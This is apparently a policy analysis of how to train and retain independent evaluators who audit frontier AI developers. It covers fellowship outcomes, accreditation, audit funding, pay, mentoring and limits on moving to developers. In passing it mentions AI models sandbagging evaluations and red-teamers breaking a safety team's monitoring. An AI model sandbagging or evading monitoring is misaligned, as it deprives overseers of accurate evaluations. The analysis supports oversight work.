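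So evaluators may do more good inside a company on an ordinary day, but they are more useful outside it when the company and its critics disagree. A government or a court would also most want an independent opinion during such a disagreement, and a developer's safety team can't provide one, however honest it is.

The loss also depends on when someone leaves. When a fellow goes straight to Google DeepMind, independent organizations lose a possible recruit, but many other people want the same few vacancies. An evaluator who leaves METR after three years is much harder to replace. If each experienced evaluator can supervise one newcomer a year, METR loses that person's work and one training place a year until it finds another supervisor. Two such departures would remove two of the 12 or so training places METR might be able to offer each year.

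The hope of a job at a developer can also do harm even if nobody moves to one. Bak-Coleman caricatures the problem in a story about a rag doll who writes a favourable report on an AI company while it is offering him shares and four times his salary. The same incentive applies to everyone who hopes for such an offer, including the majority who never get one.

The hope of being hired by a developer might not always make evaluators lenient. A safety team that wants its monitoring fixed has good reason to hire whoever broke it most thoroughly, so an ambitious young red-teamer may do best by being ruthless. Leniency is a bigger danger in judgements that can't be scored, such as whether a company's overall risk is "low", which the new audit laws are likely to require.

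On balance, a move to a developer's safety team is a loss to independent evaluation, even when it is a gain for AI safety. Programmes that report one figure for both count such a move as a success. That may be fair by their own aims, since MATS never promised to staff audits, but readers can learn little from these success rates about how many people will be available for independent evaluation.

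### What a real retention rate would need

MATS admits in *Impact Analyst* (2026) that its view of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be". In September 2026 it advertised for someone to collect and analyse data on what happens to its fellows. The analyst will decide what to record and how often, combine old records, and have informed people check random samples. The analyst was to start by 1 December 2026, so results are some way off.

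The advertisement doesn't mention separating developers from independent employers, and without that split a better pipeline would only produce a more accurate version of the 80%. For each graduate, the useful record would contain:

- the employer and the team, with developers' safety teams in a category of their own
- whether the person spends most of their time evaluating frontier models
- both of these facts at fixed points, say six months, two years and five years after the programme
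- any spell at a developer in between, so that people who went and came back don't look as if they never left
- the subject of the fellowship project, because a mathematician who never meant to evaluate anything shouldn't count as a lost evaluator.

The rate should cover everyone who finished, with the people nobody could trace shown separately. Most of the employment information is on public profiles, as the review of 647 alumni showed, and MATS said in 2024 that it was already looking up where each of its alumni worked.

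One cohort wouldn't be enough to estimate precisely what share of graduates work as independent evaluators. If about a third of a MATS cohort does evaluation projects, that is roughly 40 people. If 12 of them, or 30%, are independent evaluators two years later, the 95% margin of error on that figure as a guide to future cohorts is about 14 percentage points, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from 16% to 44%. That range is wider than the 10% to 30% that had to be assumed when estimating the number of new evaluators. Combining three cohorts would reduce the margin to about eight points.

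Retention alone also can't show what a programme caused, since some fellows would have become evaluators without it. MATS says it wants to measure this. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 applicants but only 126 received offers, and the other 63, whom mentors also wanted, are a decent comparison group. If nearly the same share of them work at AISI and METR in 2028, the fellowship made less difference than its alumni think. This comparison would be a far better test than asking satisfied alumni, although the groups aren't quite alike, because mentors presumably ranked the successful applicants higher.

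Employers hold the other half of the data. METR, Apollo and AISI could each publish the percentage of recruits who stay for two years, as SignalFire calculated for the developers, and say where the leavers went. Destinations matter because an evaluator who goes from METR to AISI lowers METR's retention rate without reducing the number of independent evaluators, while one who goes to OpenAI lowers both. If the employers also asked each leaver why they left, and published the answers in aggregate, readers could tell whether people left because of shares, access or a visa.

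## What would train more evaluators and keep them outside developers?

Paying experienced evaluators to supervise newcomers, and paying the newcomers to stay, would probably do more than adding fellowship places. Fellowships already turn away people whom mentors wanted, and METR can take on only as many recruits as its senior staff can supervise. Most public proposals start instead with who should license and pay auditors. Those questions also affect training, because few people will spend years learning a job that might disappear with the next grant.

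| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who pays or would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation of frontier auditors | proposed; California has a registry for AI auditors in general | not settled |
| A shared fund for audits | proposed | developers |
| AVERI's standards work | under way | donors |
| Government audits while outside bodies grow | bill in preparation | presumably taxpayers |
| Pay near developers' rates | at METR, but not at AISI | donors |
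| Posts of up to two years after a fellowship | some, through MATS | donors |
| Senior evaluators with paid time to mentor | part of some jobs; no dedicated scheme that is public | employers |
| Service commitments | no known scheme for evaluators | whoever funds the training |
| Limits on moving to a developer | proposed; METR discloses job talks | evaluators, unless someone compensates them |

### Accreditation and an "auditor of auditors"

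Brundage and colleagues want the field to set up a tiered accreditation programme. Everyone would start with a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add endorsements in specialities such as capability evaluation or biosecurity. Organisations could also earn accreditation, based on their certified staff and quality-control systems.

An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the organizations that audit AI developers. It would be based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The AI version would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It might, for example, give a second auditor the same access as the first and see whether they reach the same conclusion. Governments would approve its standards,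 but it could pay staff more than governments do.

A certificate would train evaluators only indirectly, by giving courses something definite to teach towards and employers a reason to pay for the teaching. Universities would probably add the most evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest extra training for graduate students, postdocs and professors, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the income from audit work. People without a certificate could still do limited technical jobs on an audit, learning under supervision before they qualified.

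Certification could help or hurt retention. If the law reserved audits for certified people, the certificate would be most valuable to those who stayed in auditing. But it would also make evaluators more attractive to developers.

Some of this has reached legislation. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the FRONTIER Act, says the bill would have the Commerce Department license IVOs and set their minimum technical qualifications. Illinois already requires its auditors to have "demonstrated competence", according to Latham & Watkins, but that is a much looser test than an exam.

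The main danger of accreditation is that it certifies people to check the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Frontier AI also changes faster than exam syllabuses usually do, so auditors would need frequent retraining.

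### What accreditation could do to small testers

Much of the cost of accreditation is the same whatever the size of the organisation. Suppose it costs $200,000 in fees and staff time. METR's payroll would be about $10 million if all 35 staff earned the bottom of its advertised range for evaluators, so accreditation would cost the equivalent of 2% of its payroll. For a testing organisation with five staff earning $150,000 each, it would cost the equivalent of 27%.

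Independence rules borrowed from accounting could exclude specialist AI testers. Other professions often start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A specialist tester with five developers as its only clients, all paying the same, would get 20% from each and exceed either threshold. A global accounting firm would pass because it has thousands of other clients, even if it knew much less about AI. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and think AI may need a higher threshold.

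New testers may also struggle to qualify for funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* suggests requiring assessors to have a record of red-teaming before they can draw on a shared fund. This is a sensible way to keep out amateurs, but a new organisation can't build a record until someone hires it.

Small testers might survive as subcontractors to large audit firms, an arrangement that Brundage and colleagues expect to be common for some years. The lead auditor would then be responsible for the scope and conclusions, so juniors at the small tester would learn to build and run evaluations but get less practice at deciding what the results mean.

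Accreditation could also help small testers. METR hardly needs a certificate because it already has a reputation, but an unknown group of good engineers needs some way to show it is competent. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from inside the audit industry, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut. A tester that reads its transcripts properly can't match the price of one that doesn't. Lower fees for small organisations and a cheap first tier would keep most of this benefit and avoid much of the harm.

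### A shared fund

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and act as an intermediary between them and developers. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to support the system, but the clearinghouse, not the developers, would assign an auditor to each audit.

This goes further than many evaluators have asked for. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter whose conditions rule out payment that depends on the findings and other significant business with the developer. They would apparently still let a developer pick an evaluator and pay it a flat fee. That evaluator would have no bonus to lose, but may still worry that the developer won't invite it back after a harsh report. Under a clearinghouse, it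 shouldn't lose its next job over such a report.

Independent evaluation would cost little relative to developers' revenue. In January, AVERI was trying to raise $13 million to fund 14 staff for two years (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*), or about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads. At this rate, the 44 staff that Massachusetts-style checks on five developers might need would cost about $20 million a year. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of AI agents. Adding that amount for each of the 20 engagements raises the total to about $28 million, or $5.7 million per developer. That is just over 1% of revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

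A fund of this size could support training as well as audits, especially if it gave testers multi-year contracts. Testers could then offer permanent jobs to juniors who would otherwise depend on the next grant.

The optional fee is the weak point. A developer that expects a bad report has the most reason to stay out, and if one large developer left, the fund might lose a fifth of its money. Making the fee compulsory would fix this but would need a much more ambitious law. The clearinghouse could also lack the independence it was meant to provide. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. A federal body that assigns auditors would be an obvious target for an administration that wanted to help a friendly company.

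Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and the businesses that buy AI, without choosing one. Insurers are appealing because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But there is little evidence on which arrangement works best.

### AVERI's standards and training

AVERI was founded to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. It doesn't intend to conduct them itself, apart from some pilot projects. Its executive director, Miles Brundage, spent seven years at OpenAI.

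Much of AVERI's work is turning broad principles into rules that an auditor can follow, such as when a developer should tell auditors how it trained a model, and whether auditors should use the developer's laptops when they handle its secrets. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls AEF-1, which AVERI staff helped to write, an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" to follow. AVERI also builds tools, including BenchRisk, which rates the quality of benchmarks. An auditor could use it to judge a developer's private tests without publishing them.

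AVERI trains a few people directly. MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)* describes a stream in which fellows get one to two hours a week with a mentor. Possible projects include rules on conflicts of interest and the design of a PCAOB for AI. Experience in financial audit, clinical trials or aviation is welcome, so the stream could bring in people who already know how to inspect a company. Paskov, AVERI's director of standards, also teaches on the Valencia programme.

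The direct effect on the number of evaluators must be small, and these fellows will learn more about designing an audit system than about testing a model. AVERI's standards would have a larger effect if universities and employers used them to decide what to teach, but nobody has to do so until a law or a big customer requires it.

AVERI's funding could also compromise its independence. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that would benefit from more audits, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. METR, by contrast, refuses gifts from developers' current employees. Brundage says no single donor provides most of AVERI's money, which limits the influence any one of them could have.

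### Letting government go first

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are preparing a bill that would have the government do some of the auditing while IVOs build up their staff. Jacobs described the plan to the site Transformer, but the bill's text had not been released when Irwin wrote about it in mid-November.

This would let audits start before there were enough IVOs to do them all. Juniors in a government unit such as CAISI would learn on real audits with legal backing, and some could move to IVOs after two or three years. That experience would train them better than a fellowship working on public models.

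But the government would have to hire from the same small pool. If CAISI recruited ten people from METR and its peers, the outside bodies would grow more slowly and the transition would take longer. Irwin also reports that most Americans working on IVOs favour them because they consider government too slow and too exposed to politics. AISI's 100 or more technical staff are some evidence against the complaint about slowness, but AISI has had unusual freedom over hiring.

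The plan would also need a rule for when the government should step back, because a temporary arrangement could otherwise easily last for decades. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to PolicyRisk, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would monitor whether the market had enough auditors. A phased law could hand over each type of audit once that office found enough qualified teams.

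### Pay, posts and mentors

**Pay.** METR already offers salaries close to OpenAI's, so the pay gap is mostly at government institutes, universities and smaller nonprofits. Raising the pay of 100 AISI technical staff by £50,000 each would cost £5 million a year before pensions and taxes, which looks affordable beside the extra £120 million the Treasury has promised. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that could compete with industry for the same recruits, including people whom ordinary federal salaries can't attract.

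Higher pay would probably help retention more than recruitment, since METR can't find enough people even at its current salaries. It also wouldn't make up for the lack of shares.

MATS already gives some fellows more time through its extension and a residency of up to two years, but placing them in junior jobs at testers would be more useful. If each post cost $250,000 a year with overheads, 20 two-year posts would cost $10 million, about a seventh of the commitments METR raised in the six months to August. Based on the earlier estimates, these posts would take 9% to 24% of the fellows who do evaluation projects each year. They would mainly help graduates whose only job offers are from developers.

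A junior evaluator with two years at METR is much more attractive to Anthropic than a new graduate, so a fixed-term post with no permanent job after it could end up training people for developers to hire.

Funding senior evaluators to teach would most directly address the shortage of mentors, the scarcest resource. If an evaluator earning $503,000 a year, the top of METR's pay range, spent half the week supervising three newcomers, that supervision would cost about $84,000 a year per newcomer. Four such mentors could supervise 12 people, about as many as METR can probably absorb in a year now. Brundage and colleagues also call for more on-the-job learning in teams drawn from several organisations.

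Those four mentors would have half as much time for audits, and the field is short of people who can lead them. A testing organization facing a deadline will be tempted to move its mentors back to urgent work. A donor could reduce this temptation by paying separately for the teaching and asking for the money back if it doesn't happen.

### Service commitments and limits on job moves

A service commitment would require trainees to work in independent evaluation for, say, two years or repay the cost of their training. The US government's CyberCorps scholarships in cybersecurity similarly require a period of government work after graduation.

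The commitment would be too weak to matter for a short fellowship. Three months of MATS's stipend come to $19,200, less than one month's pay at the bottom of OpenAI's advertised range, so a developer could cover the repayment with a small signing bonus. A commitment attached to a four-year doctorate would be harder to buy out. But AISI and METR have so few junior vacancies that holding graduates to it would be unfair, because they could owe money when no job was available. It would make more sense to guarantee them a job before asking for the commitment.

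Limits on job moves are meant to stop evaluators from going easy on a future employer. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods. A bill in the New York State Senate would let a state office bar verifiers' employees from working for a frontier developer for some time after they leave. As worded, the ban could cover every frontier developer, including ones the person had never evaluated.

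A narrow limit would do little for retention, since someone who had just evaluated OpenAI could still go to Anthropic. A broad limit would keep more people outside developers, but it would also deter some recruits. A young engineer who isn't sure about a career in evaluation may want to keep the option of joining a developer, and would have to give it up for a year or more just to try the job. Compensation would help, but six months' paid leave at METR's lowest salary would cost $143,000 per leaver.

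Testers can't easily impose such limits themselves, because METR, OpenAI and Anthropic are all based in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop people from taking another job. Financial auditing restricts the hiring company instead. Since 2002, US law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a public company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. The person may take the job, but the company then has to find another auditor. A similar rule for AI would discourage a developer from hiring its best assessor, but good testers are so few that barring one from assessing the developer for a year might hurt the public more than the developer.

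### Hire from developers or train newcomers?

People who want more evaluators quickly have good reasons to recruit them from developers. Today's new fellows will still be junior when Illinois's audits begin. A researcher who has spent five years at Google DeepMind could be useful within weeks and would know which internal records to ask for. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding everyone who owns shares in a developer could leave too few qualified auditors.

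Their own safeguards limit how much this would help, however. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, and because many developers are still private, former employees may be unable to sell theirs quickly. If a long cooling-off period proved too restrictive, recent staff could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions. These rules are sensible, but people who can lead audits are in shortest supply, and the rules would keep many of the new arrivals from leading audits of their former employers.

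Retraining biologists or software engineers as evaluators adds people to the field, while hiring from a developer's safety team leaves a gap there. Newcomers also usually have no shares in a developer or former colleagues there to protect, and they are less likely to have picked up a developer's blind spots.

The two approaches work together better than this suggests if the people hired from developers teach. Suppose the field starts with 12 supervisors who each train one newcomer a year, and newcomers can supervise others after two years. The table compares this with hiring six experienced people from developers at the start.

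| | Train newcomers only | Hire six, who do audits | Hire six, who also supervise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers trained in year 1 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Year 2 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Year 3 | 24 | 24 | 36 |
| Year 4 | 36 | 36 | 54 |
| Total added, including the six | 84 | 90 | 132 |

Real numbers would be lower, because the example assumes that nobody leaves and that there is money for everyone. In the example, the six add 48 people in four years if they supervise, but only six if they don't. A tester that hires from OpenAI to meet a deadline and then keeps those people on audits full time adds only the people it hired.

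Brundage suggested to Kahn that a third source could be "dream teams" drawn from existing audit firms, cybersecurity testers, safety nonprofits and universities, so that no one person needed every skill. This would add experienced people without taking them from developers. But the teams would be harder to run, since each member might assume that someone else had checked the crucial claim. Cybersecurity testers would also still need to learn how models sandbag.

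Deadlines matter wherever the staff come from. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than the field can do well encourages auditors to cut corners, and they want regular public reports on the field's capacity. A legislature could first require compliance audits, which people from other professions can learn fairly quickly, and use those reports to add full model evaluations as more teams become able to lead them. The drawback is that developers would meanwhile keep releasing models with only voluntary checks on the most serious risks.
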